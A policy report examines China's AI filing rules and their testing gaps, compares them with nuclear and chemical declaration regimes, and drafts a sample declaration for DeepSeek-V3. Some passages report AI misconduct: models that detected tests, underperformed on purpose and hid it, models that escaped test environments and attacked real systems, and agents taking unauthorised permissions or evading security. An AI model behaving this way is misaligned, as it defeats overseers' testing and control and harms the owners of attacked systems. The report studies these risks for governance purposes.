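No rule requires a filing test to include a question about making a nerve agent, so a company can pass without asking one. If a company did include such a question, perhaps under the promotion of terrorism, a human marker would presumably reject a helpful answer.

A refusal would also reveal little about what the model can do. The unfiltered test account removes the company's moderation layer, but the model itself may still have been trained to refuse certain requests. Someone who downloads the weights can often train it to stop refusing. Testers would have to remove the model's safeguards and test it on expert tasks to find out how much help it could give without them.

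On cyberattack, the standard mostly covers defence. It includes a check for backdoors, which protects a model against attackers, but an agreement would also need to measure how well the model can attack other systems. In July 2026, the American and British AI safety institutes tested this ability in Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, using 41 tasks from ExploitBench, a set of exercises in attacking real software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the tasks. The most capable closed models, without their safeguards, did so in 20 tasks on average. Chinese model filings do not produce a comparable measurement.

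Loss of control is the hardest of the three to test with questions and answers. Testers need to give the model tools and a task, then watch whether it takes permissions it was not given or resists being switched off. The model might also deceive them, as in cases TC260 describes where models recognised that they were being tested, deliberately performed worse and concealed it. A model that behaved well only during tests could pass every part of GB/T 45654-2025.

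In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank, updated its AI safety benchmark. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the new version covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The academy answers to the industry ministry, not the CAC, and its benchmark is not part of GB/T 45654-2025. China seems to have at least the beginnings of the technical capacity to test for these dangers, but no rule that makes a company take the tests before it receives a filing number.

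### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, launched the model GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners could use it in controlled environments.

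Z.ai's own tests explain the caution. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, below Mythos 5's 78.0% but more than double the 24.4% of its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

Z.ai achieved this by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its architecture or training a new model from scratch. The company wanted to make the model better at finding security flaws. The training also doubled the model's ability to exploit them, which was unintended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

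A new assessment by the company under GB/T 45654-2025 would not have measured this change, and the CAC's public list might well look the same before and after it. An agreement that counted only models trained from scratch would also have missed it.

The delay seems to have been Z.ai's own decision. Both accounts attribute the two-week delay and the restricted access to the company, and neither mentions a Chinese rule or an official order. In July, the heads of Chinese AI companies had told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to keep their weights closed.

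The filing rules would not explain the delay either. They apply to public services, yet Z.ai opened subscriptions and paid access to the model at launch and held back only the weights. A company waiting for a filing number would have had more reason to release the weights and hold back the service. Officials may have given advice in private, but no filing rule required Z.ai to hold back the weights.

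Z.ai's precaution was also temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Z.ai planned to publish the model's weights after the two weeks, and it acknowledged that it would then have no control over how people changed or used the model. Other governments learned of the danger because Z.ai announced it, and they could not have learned of it from the CAC's lists.

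### How official attention has moved

Chinese officials have been writing about these dangers since at least September 2024, when TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, that version already mentioned that AI could help people obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it described an extreme case in which AI became self-aware and escaped human control.

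Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, put more emphasis on practical measures, such as emergency shutdown and reverting to an earlier version of a model. It also added a principle on preventing loss of control. In China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the framework also calls for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks.

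The second version also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the level depends on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. The filing rules have no criterion for intelligence. TC260 was inviting experts to help write a national standard for grading AI applications. If the CAC linked that standard to filing, a system's capability could for the first time affect what its developer had to report. But a standard for applications might not cover a model that a company had never released.

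TC260 published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to an official announcement on the Xinhua news agency's website, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), the CAC guided the work and one of its technical centres helped draft the text. The framework is therefore reasonable evidence of what the regulator thinks.

The preface to version 3.0 warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may lose the ability to predict or control its development. The list of risks includes models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, evade security measures or refuse their users' instructions. The section on cyberattacks describes AI agents that decide to attack a computer system while pursuing a legitimate task. The document also has an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

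Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong had made similar points at a press conference. Wang is a senior cybersecurity official at the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office, the Party body that shares its staff with the CAC. 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports Wang's warning that an "extreme risk of loss of control" was emerging. Wang cited recent incidents in which models under evaluation had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems.

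The remarks on biology were much milder. Wang said that AI makes it easier to enter fields such as biology and genetics and could lead people to breach research ethics. Concordia AI's headline fairly described the statement as being about AI and biological risk, but Wang did not mention weapons in the published account. A verifier should not assume that the CAC and foreign governments have the same biological danger in mind.

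Xi Jinping had also raised loss of control in his July speech at the Shanghai conference. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* calls this his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI, but cautions that China's leaders may not share the concerns of the international AI safety community.

### Whether the new concerns have reached the filings

None of these statements changes what Lychee Chat has to submit, because the Framework is guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that version 3.0 is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, took a similar view of version 2.0 and suggested that it might preview future technical standards or regulations.

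So far, no binding rule or draft standard appears to have added tests for weapons, cyberattack or loss of control to model filing, though several recent measures could have done so. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the revised Cybersecurity Law's new clause on AI creates no new legal requirements, and a guide to AI emergencies mentions frontier risks only briefly. The CAC's December 2025 draft rules on companion apps again applied only to services for the public in mainland China.

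Change is most likely to come through standards. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, and in February 2026 Concordia AI was watching for the committee's updated plan for AI safety standards. The committee has also published a 90-page report on AI agents. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report deals mainly with immediate problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though some of its measures would limit an agent's autonomy.

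Officials admit that testing is incomplete. When version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out, Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's technical centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards (央广网, China National Radio's website, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Better tests of safeguards could help prevent misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, but Wang did not mention those dangers specifically.

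The reports from Shanghai suggest that content is still the main concern. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" meant, in practice, security and control of information. Graylin found that officials paid comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and that companies largely left loss of control out of their priorities. The companies mostly treated safety as compliance with government rules. If that is right, few will test for catastrophic risks until a rule requires it.

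Graylin's evidence comes from conversations with unnamed people at one conference, two months before version 3.0 appeared, and official thinking may have changed since. But enforcement still fits Graylin's description. The CAC reported that in the second phase of its 2026 campaign on AI, it removed more than 5.61 million pieces of illegal or harmful information and acted against over 49,000 accounts. The example cases in its account, which 光明网 republished, concerned matters such as false information, impersonation, violent or sexual content and harm to children. This is only weak support for Graylin, because the CAC had designed that phase to deal with harmful content.

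Inspections of services that had already completed filing or registration provide stronger support. On 6 December 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau reported that most operators still concentrated protective resources on making models "say fewer wrong things" and lacked controls they could verify over what happened to outputs and data. The bureau said that filing is a condition of market entry and does not prove that a service is safe. It recommended better detection of the intent behind high-risk requests, but its recommendations did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

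The Framework is therefore better evidence of what the CAC might require in future than of what a filing contains today. Graylin expected China to be more receptive to proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks than to proposals about loss of control. The official statements of September 2026 suggest that proposals about loss of control are less likely to fail than they seemed in July.

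Cyberattack still looks like the easiest danger to add to the filings. Chinese officials already describe it as a present threat, and Z.ai has shown that a Chinese company can measure it and publish the results. The CAC could probably add a test for it by revising GB/T 45654-2025, without new legislation, but the test would apply only to models that companies wanted to offer the Chinese public.

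## How have national reporting systems fed international declarations before?

The CAC built its filing systems to regulate content at home, not for foreign readers, but other Chinese authorities already collect reports from companies and send them abroad. Every year, Chinese chemical plants report their production to the industry ministry, which turns the figures into a declaration for an international organisation. The organisation's inspectors then visit some of the plants. Nuclear safeguards, an older and stricter system, work similarly in most other countries.

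### The nuclear model

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept *safeguards*, the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each state signs its own agreement with the agency, based on the IAEA's template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. China is one of the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, so it does not have to place all its civilian material under safeguards.

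The template leaves much of the work to the state. Each state must run a national accounting system that measures the nuclear material its facilities receive, produce, ship and lose, and estimates the error in these measurements. Facilities must keep their records for at least five years. The IAEA then verifies the system's findings. It must make full use of the state's accounts and avoid repeating work unnecessarily, but its inspectors also take their own measurements. When it decides how often to inspect, it considers how good the state's accounts are and how independent the accounting system is of the companies that run the facilities.

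A state must send an initial report on all the nuclear material that the agreement covers within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The agency uses this report to draw up an inventory for the whole country, then updates the inventory with later reports and its own findings.

The state also provides *design information* on each facility, including its purpose, capacity, location, layout and accounting procedures. For a new facility, the state must provide this information as early as possible before any nuclear material arrives. The agency uses it to divide the site into areas where it can measure everything that enters and leaves, and may send inspectors to check that the information is accurate. If a state considers a design particularly sensitive, the agency can study the documents on the state's premises instead of taking copies.

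After that, the state reports every change in its stocks within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred. It also sends a balance each time a facility counts its material. Suppose a fuel factory starts with 2,000 kg of enriched uranium, receives a delivery that the sender weighed at 600 kg and ships 550 kg. Its books show 2,050 kg. But the factory weighs the delivery at 598 kg, so the accountants record a difference of 2 kg and adjust the total to 2,048 kg. At the next count, staff find 2,045 kg, and the missing 3 kg is the *material unaccounted for*.

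If the measurements are accurate to within 5 kg, a gap of 3 kg may just be weighing error, while a gap of 30 kg would need another explanation. The agency's technical conclusion for each area is therefore the amount of material unaccounted for over a period, with limits of accuracy.

These sums are possible because every state uses the same units, such as grams of plutonium. To plan inspections, the agency also converts different materials into "effective kilograms", which give more weight to material closer to being usable in a bomb. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, and so do 625 kg of uranium enriched to 4% or ten tonnes of natural uranium. A facility receives at most one routine inspection a year if it holds no more than five effective kilograms and handles no more than that annually. Each larger reactor adds 50 inspector-days to the country's maximum.

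During an inspection, the agency's staff compare the state's reports with the facility's records, measure the material and take samples. They may also use seals and surveillance equipment. They usually give a day to a week's notice, but some routine visits can be unannounced. If the agency finds the state's information inadequate, it can ask for a *special inspection*, which may include places that routine inspectors do not visit.

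The template has limits. Inspectors on routine visits can enter only agreed points within a facility, and the accounting rules do not apply to uranium mines. A state can also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty permits, such as fuelling a submarine's reactor. It must tell the agency the quantity and composition of the material, but need not reveal classified details of the activity. Negotiators of an AI agreement who wanted to keep military projects secret could consider a similar rule, requiring a state to declare the total computing capacity it had set aside for military use but nothing about the projects themselves.

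### North Korea's first declaration

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until 10 April 1992. It submitted its initial report on 4 May, well before the deadline, and inspections began the same month. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes what followed.

North Korea had declared a small amount of plutonium and some waste solutions. It said that both came from a single operation in 1990, when it *reprocessed* used fuel from an experimental reactor, chemically separating the plutonium from the rest of the fuel. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. By July the agency had found that the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel in the reactor nor the waste.

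Samples can reveal this because the mix of isotopes in plutonium depends partly on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should also be consistent with each other. North Korea could not control what the laboratory would find in the samples, so the results provided an independent check on the report it had written.

The agency concluded that North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel than it had declared and might have additional plutonium, which could amount to grams or kilograms. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* states less cautiously that the analysis suggested undeclared plutonium existed. An error in a declared item therefore gave inspectors reason to doubt that the declaration was complete, even though they had found no undeclared material.

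AI filings contain few figures that must agree with one another in this way. Lychee Chat, the imaginary Guangzhou company, reports its monthly users, its datasets and its test results, but an official can't calculate one of these from the others. A false statement about the model's training might not conflict with anything else in the filing.

The dispute then turned to two sites near the reactor. The United States had given the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures that looked like nuclear waste stores. Inspectors briefly visited a building at one suspect site in September 1992, but saw only the part above ground. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level.

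North Korea refused further access, arguing that the sites were military and that the IAEA should not have used information from a third party. The IAEA replied that it had no interest in military activities unrelated to nuclear material, but that military sites were not exempt from inspection. On 9 February 1993 the agency's head formally requested access to both sites. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

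The inspectors found the discrepancy in only about two months, but they could not make North Korea explain it. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002), the agency still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration ten years later.

### The search for undeclared activity

Iraq had already exposed a more serious weakness by running a secret nuclear weapons programme while under a full safeguards agreement. The IAEA later acknowledged in its account of the reforms that its system had focused mainly on material and activities that states declared. The cases of Iraq and North Korea persuaded the agency that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities.

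The agency could do some of this under its existing agreements but needed new legal powers for the rest. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state can sign alongside the first. Besides its stocks of nuclear material, a state that signs the protocol declares its uranium mines, certain research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of specialised equipment such as parts for enrichment centrifuges. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice.

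These extra declarations make a secret programme harder to hide, because a state has to conceal its equipment, research and supplies as well as the final product. AI filings resemble the older approach, since they describe only finished services.

### China's chemical declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997, with China as an original member. It bans chemical weapons and requires states to declare the civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals, because many weapons ingredients also have industrial uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives the declarations and inspects the plants.

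China signed the Convention in 1993 and issued domestic rules two years later. The State Council's *中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例* (1995) divides controlled chemicals into four classes: chemicals that can serve as weapons, their precursors, the main raw materials for making them, and a broad group of other organic chemicals. Article 5 requires companies that make, sell or use controlled chemicals to report their data and the purpose of use to the authorities.

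That regulation gives public safety and environmental protection as its aims and never mentions the Convention. The lower-ranking implementing rules, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (2018), link it to the Convention. They require companies to help with China's national declarations and, above certain production thresholds, to accept OPCW inspections. A company must answer the inspectors' questions, let them see the areas their mandate covers and cooperate with sampling.

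The treaty has also changed the domestic rules. In a note explaining a draft of the revised rules, the ministry wrote that the OPCW was shifting its focus from destroying old weapons to monitoring industry. China had more sites open to inspection than any other country, so the shift affected it most and it had to adapt its rules.

### How a factory's figures reach The Hague

The ministry set out the procedure in detail in February 2025, according to ChemRadar's *National Controlled Chemicals Data Reporting and Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration Work Standards* (2025), an entry in a database of chemical regulations. Under these rules, the ministry's Convention office sends out two notices a year, one for the past year's activities and one for the next year's plans. Companies have 35 working days from each notice to enter their data in an online system and send stamped copies to local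 officials.

The city authority checks the figures and may arrange a visit to the factory. The provincial authority then compares them with the company's earlier reports, similar companies' reports and the information in the company's permits. It sends the results to the national office within 50 working days of the notice. If the national office finds a mistake, the company has three working days to correct it. The office combines the data into a national declaration, obtains official approval and submits the declaration to the OPCW through diplomatic channels.

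A company may have to correct its declaration because a Chinese inspection reveals an error, or because the OPCW queries a figure or asks for a change after a visit. The company then normally has ten working days to send the correction to the national office. Each plant also has a code that the company may not change at will in later declarations, so officials and inspectors can follow the same plant over time.

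Companies must file some reports before the activity they describe. A company that plans to exceed its forecast production or use of the chemicals covered by this rule must report the change at least 20 working days in advance. It also needs approval before it builds a plant for the more sensitive chemicals. Chinese officials therefore learn of a plant and its planned output before production starts, whereas the CAC may first learn of a model after its training has finished.

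As with AI, companies have more to fear from losing their business than from the fines, which are small. A company can be fined up to 50,000 yuan for concealing data and up to 30,000 yuan for obstructing an international inspection, compared with up to 100,000 yuan for failing to file an algorithm. But companies need a special permit to make the more sensitive chemicals, and to get one they must be able to meet the Convention's requirements and have had no violations in the previous five years.

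### How many sites and inspections

In March 2016 China declared 1,347 industrial facilities, of which 1,140 made chemicals in the broad fourth class, according to *Submission of National Declarations to OPCW*. By 2023 it had 1,450 declared plant sites, 1,390 of them above the threshold for inspection. *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts this at about 28% of the world's inspectable sites.

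By April 2023 the OPCW had carried out 621 inspections in China. Of these, 475 were under the Convention's article on permitted activities, which covers industry, and 146 concerned chemical weapons that Japan abandoned there during the Second World War. The total rose to 701 by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (China's State Council Information Office, 2025). No other country had received as many. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) gives a total of 710 by March 2025.

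These figures suggest that inspectors visited about 20 civilian sites a year between April 2023 and the end of 2024. At that rate, visiting all 1,390 sites once would take roughly 70 years. The OPCW inspects the riskier sites more often and selects many of the others at random, so no company can be sure it won't be inspected. An AI verifier could also check a small share of filed services, but only if companies believed that any service might be chosen.

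China also declares a military laboratory at the Institute of Chemical Defence, which belongs to its Academy of Military Sciences. The Convention allows a state to make small quantities of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as protection. The OPCW made a technical visit to the laboratory in June 2019. The precedent is narrow because the treaty strictly limits such facilities and China chose which one to declare. Still, China declared a military site when a treaty required it, even though a civilian ministry runs its reporting system.

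China seems to accept regular visits to declared factories but to object much more to investigations that assign blame. It voted against the OPCW's budget for five consecutive years because the budget funded investigators who identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Convention also lets one member demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another, but no state is known to have used this power.

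### Why honest declarations disagree

A Chinese chemical company reports the amount of pure chemical in what it sells, which it calculates by multiplying the product's weight by its concentration. If a company makes 230 tonnes of a solution that is 85% a chemical from the third class, it reports 195.5 tonnes. This puts the site below the Convention's inspection threshold for such chemicals, which is 200 tonnes a year, although the solution's full weight is above it.

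Other definitions are harder to apply. Some rules apply to plants that make organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in chemical weapons. A plant counts only if it makes more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical in a year. A plant that makes 20 tonnes each of two such chemicals does not count, even though its total is 40 tonnes.

Mistakes in states' declarations are common. In a position paper for the Convention's 2023 review conference, China (2023) listed the items that OPCW inspectors most often found to be wrong, including a plant's main activities, production capacity and product codes, and the number of plants on a site. China blamed many discrepancies on different interpretations of the rules and asked the OPCW for clearer guidance.

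In 2018 China tried to solve part of the problem itself. It compiled a catalogue of around 9,000 organic chemicals, with the correct code and other details for each, and cross-checked it with the OPCW. It published the catalogue in 2019 for anyone to download.

Trade creates another kind of mismatch. If a ship leaves one country on 28 December and arrives in another on 9 January, the exporter may count the cargo in one year and the importer in the next. The countries may also disagree about whether a port on the way was the destination. According to China, expert meetings at the OPCW had concluded that such mismatches came from differences in how countries collect trade data, not from neglect or deliberate lies.

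The examples make this explanation plausible, although China has an interest in it because it declares more plants than any other country and so has more chances to make mistakes. Declarations about AI would probably lead to similar disputes. One company might count its failed training runs while another leaves them out, or two companies might each count the same joint run. A verifier that treated every discrepancy as a sign of cheating would soon make more accusations than it could investigate.

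### Reports that nobody verifies

China has also made international reports that inspectors cannot check. In 1997 it joined eight other states in agreeing to publish annual figures for their civilian plutonium. The IAEA circulates these figures in a series called INFCIRC/549 but does not verify them.

China stopped issuing statements after the one covering 2016 and had not resumed by 2024. The commitment was voluntary, so the agency could not demand the missing figures. Other governments lost a regular source of information just as they had more reason to want it, because China was expanding its ability to reprocess nuclear fuel and building a fast reactor, a type that can produce large amounts of plutonium. The halt does not prove that China diverted civilian plutonium to weapons.

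China has been more consistent with its reports under the Biological Weapons Convention. It has submitted one every year since 1989, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). The reports cover disease outbreaks, laboratories with the highest level of biological protection, defence research, vaccine factories, publications and national laws. The foreign ministry is the national contact point, and several other ministries share responsibility for carrying out the treaty.

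States call these reports *confidence-building measures*. The treaty has no international body like the OPCW to check them by inspecting laboratories. Other governments can compare a report with scientific papers, satellite images and their own intelligence, but they have no right to visit a laboratory that seems to be missing from the report.

China says it wants this to change. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty failed, and states created a new working group in 2022. In a paper for the group, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that a verification mechanism would be the most effective way to ensure compliance and build trust. China gives up little by supporting verification while other states have not agreed on it, so the statement is weak evidence that Beijing would accept intrusive inspections. But it makes it harder for China to argue that verification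 is wrong in principle.

Unverified reports can still be useful because they give other states something to question, and a long series makes sudden changes easier to notice. If China sent another government an annual list of its filed AI services, the list could be useful in the same limited way. But the list would not be enough for an agreement in which one country stopped a valuable project because it believed the other had stopped too.

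### Whether AI filings meet the same conditions

Four features of the nuclear and chemical systems made domestic records useful abroad. States count the same things in the same units, they are legally required to declare them, a national authority collects the information, and an international body has the right to check it. The table compares these systems with the weaker ones and with China's AI filings.

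| System | Common unit | Duty to declare abroad | Who collects the information | International right to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Weight of each nuclear material | Binding | National accounting system | Yes |
| Chemical declarations | Weight of pure chemical, number of plants | Binding | National authority | Yes |
| Plutonium statements | Weight of plutonium | Voluntary | National government | No |
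| Biological reports | Mostly lists and descriptions | Political commitment | National government | No |
| China's AI filings | Number of algorithms and services | None | CAC | No |

China stopped publishing its plutonium statements even though they had a suitable common unit and the government had the figures. A common unit and a competent authority are therefore not enough if a state can stop reporting without breaking an obligation.

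Of the requirements for international declarations, China's AI filing system comes closest to meeting the need for a national authority. The CAC's system looks much like the one for chemicals, in which local officials check the data before the national office compiles it. The CAC has also tested many of the models itself, whereas the officials who check chemical figures often work from documents.

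But the chemical system also has an inter-ministerial body of 17 government departments and can draw on information from well beyond the industry ministry. An AI declaration that covered military projects, research laboratories and data centres would need a similar arrangement, because the CAC could not get all the information from its filings.

Companies must file with the CAC, but no filing rule requires them to supply information for a foreign declaration. The chemical rules suggest that China could add such a duty without replacing its existing rules. The text of the 1995 regulation dealt only with domestic safety, and the ministry's implementing rules connected it to the treaty.

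China's AI filing system differs from these precedents because China built it before any international agreement and for another purpose. China had already signed the Chemical Weapons Convention when it wrote the 1995 regulation, so it could choose categories that fitted the treaty. The IAEA's template likewise specifies what states' accounting systems must measure. For AI, negotiators would have to either accept the CAC's categories or persuade China to collect different information.

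Deciding what to count could take time. China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and the treaty entered into force four years later, a longer period than model filing has existed. If AI negotiators took that long, the models that prompted the talks would be obsolete before the first declaration.

The lack of a common unit is a more fundamental problem. China counts filed services, but another country might count models or training runs, and the totals would not be comparable. The test results in the filings do not solve this, because each company writes its own questions.

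Training compute could provide a common unit, but the filing rules do not require a record of it. Counting a company's models also would not show whether one had been copied, because the original would still be there, whereas removing uranium from a factory reduces the factory's stock.

Computing time is easier to balance. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose its owner declares a training run that used 2.8 million of them, about as many as DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. The other 4.4 million must have been used for other work or left idle, and the owner could be asked to show which. The accounts would resemble the fuel factory's, with chip-hours in place of kilograms. Lychee's filing does not contain the figures needed for this calculation.

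AI filings do not meet the last condition at all. The CAC can use test accounts to examine a model, but no rule requires a company to give one to a foreign inspector. China's implementing rules for chemicals require companies to admit OPCW inspectors and cooperate with sampling. China could write a similar rule for AI if it joined an agreement that required one.

The extent of the right to inspect would matter as much as its existence. Inspectors who could examine only the services on the CAC's list would be in the IAEA's position in Iraq, where it had been inspecting the nuclear material that the government declared.

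## What would an AI declaration drawn from Chinese filings contain?

Nobody in China or abroad appears to have published a proposal for turning China's AI filings into declarations to other states, and Pi and colleagues do not suggest one. Any design therefore has to combine existing parts. The most useful are the filings themselves, Western proposals for national registries of large models, and some forms that Chinese institutions already use for other purposes. No government is known to have considered combining them.

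### Proposals for model registries

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) called on governments to register generative models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Developers would tell their own government, in confidence, about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

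Hadfield was also a co-author of a much more detailed plan, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*. Their registry would record:

- the developer's legal identity and an emergency contact
- a name for each version of the model, its release date and whether it is still on the market
- which parts of the model are open
- the number of parameters, or weights, and a general description of the architecture
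- the training compute, including any later training
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the hardware
- the security measures that protect the model
- the results of the developer's tests
- the model's functions and how the developer monitors it after release

This registry would not set safety standards or reject any models. China's model filing system has nearly the opposite strengths, since officials can keep a model off the market but are not known to systematically collect information on the scale of its training.

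Both proposals are for national registries. McKernon and colleagues want countries to use compatible fields, so that one country could accept a registration made in another, and to share information in an emergency. Mutual recognition would mainly save paperwork for companies that operate in several countries, whereas a declaration has to convince a government that may distrust the country making it. Compatible fields would still help by making the two countries' figures comparable.

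### Which fields the filings could supply

The table sorts the possible fields of a declaration by how much China would have to change to fill them in.

| Availability | Field | Position today |
|---|---|---|
| Already held | Developer | Companies submit a business licence |
| Already held | Responsible person | Companies submit an identity document and proof of employment |
| Already held | Service | Companies describe its functions and report monthly users |
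| Already held | Test results | Companies submit a self-assessment, and officials run their own tests |
| Small change | Model version | Filings describe a service, which may run several versions over time |
| Small change | Base model | Registered applications name the model they call; the public list does not name the base of an adapted model |
| Small change | Release date | The CAC knows when it issued a number, but release may come earlier or later |
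| New legal duty | Training compute | No known filing requirement |
| New legal duty | Chips and sites | No known requirement to list them |
| New legal duty | Dangerous-capability results | No required tests |
| New legal duty | Internal use | Exempt |

The small changes would add a few lines to the model filing form, which may already include some of them. Britain's register has a field for the model's version, according to Pi and colleagues, and that field isn't specific to Britain.

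A base model field would let a verifier group services built on the same model. If Lychee Chat and eleven other companies each adapted the same open model, the CAC's list would not show that their services were related. With the field, a verifier who learned of a dangerous flaw in the original model could find all twelve services. Officials should often have this information already, because an adapted model usually needs a full filing. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from the consultancy AppInChina, says that merging models or substantially altering the safety layer is likely to require one too.

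Peking University already collects much of this from its own staff and students. On the university's May 2026 registration form for AI models, project leaders give the base model, its filing number and whether it is Chinese or foreign. They also give the number and maker of the training chips, the province or country of any outside servers, and the amount of training data of each type. The form covers projects still in development and models that only researchers use, both of which the CAC's rules exempt. The CAC may not ask for the same details, but the form suggests a Chinese developer could supply them without much trouble.

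The university could not calculate training compute from these answers, however. It would know how much text went into a model and how many chips a project used, but not how many parameters the model had or how long the project used the chips.

A subsidy scheme in Shanghai shows that local officials can collect the missing figures, at least from companies that apply. The city offers "compute vouchers" towards the cost of renting chips to develop large models and AI agents (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市"模塑申城"工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, 2026). On the claim form, a company gives the type and number of chips, the start and end times, the model's parameter count and the amount of training data. It must also have logs ready for spot checks. But applying is voluntary, and companies that use their own chips can't claim.

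The CAC might be able to add training compute to the model filing form without a new law, but the form would cover only models that companies offered to the public. To get figures for unreleased models, China would need a rule that applied to developers whether or not they had a public service.

### A declaration for DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and published unusually detailed figures about it, so V3 is a good test of what the registry could contribute. Pi and colleagues found two DeepSeek entries in the algorithm registry, the first from six months before V3. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis by the research firm Trivium China, counted three. The two teams may have grouped companies or lists differently, but a verifier would want a fixed identifier for each developer to prevent such disagreements.

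Most of the technical information comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024). The release date is in *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on building new models from DeepSeek's. A description of the training data comes from the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* by Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers on their openness.

| Field | Entry for V3 | Source |
|---|---|---|
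| Developer | DeepSeek | Registry |
| Service | An entry from June 2024, before V3 existed | Registry |
| Responsible person | Not public | CAC's files |
| Official test results | Not public | CAC's files, if V3 went through model filing |
| Model version | DeepSeek-V3 | Technical report |
| Base model | None, but a model from the R1 series helped to train it | Technical report |
| Release date | December 2024 | *Assembly of Experts* |
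| Parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active at a time | Technical report |
| Training data | 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books | Technical report and Stanford CRFM |
| Training compute | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Calculation from the technical report |
| Chips | 2,048 Nvidia H800s, for 2.788 million chip-hours in total | Technical report |
| Site | Unknown | None |
| Dangerous-capability results | None | None |
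| Internal use | Unknown | None |

The registry supplied only the developer's name and a service that V3 may later have powered. DeepSeek chose to publish nearly everything else. If it had kept its technical report private, a declaration based on the public registry would have been almost empty, and even the CAC's confidential files might not have included the compute and chip details.

The training compute is an estimate from a standard rule of thumb. For each *token*, a word or part of a word, the model does about two operations with each parameter to make a prediction. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. That makes six operations per parameter per token. V3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only a small part of its network for any one token, so the calculation counts only the 37 billion active parameters:

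6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

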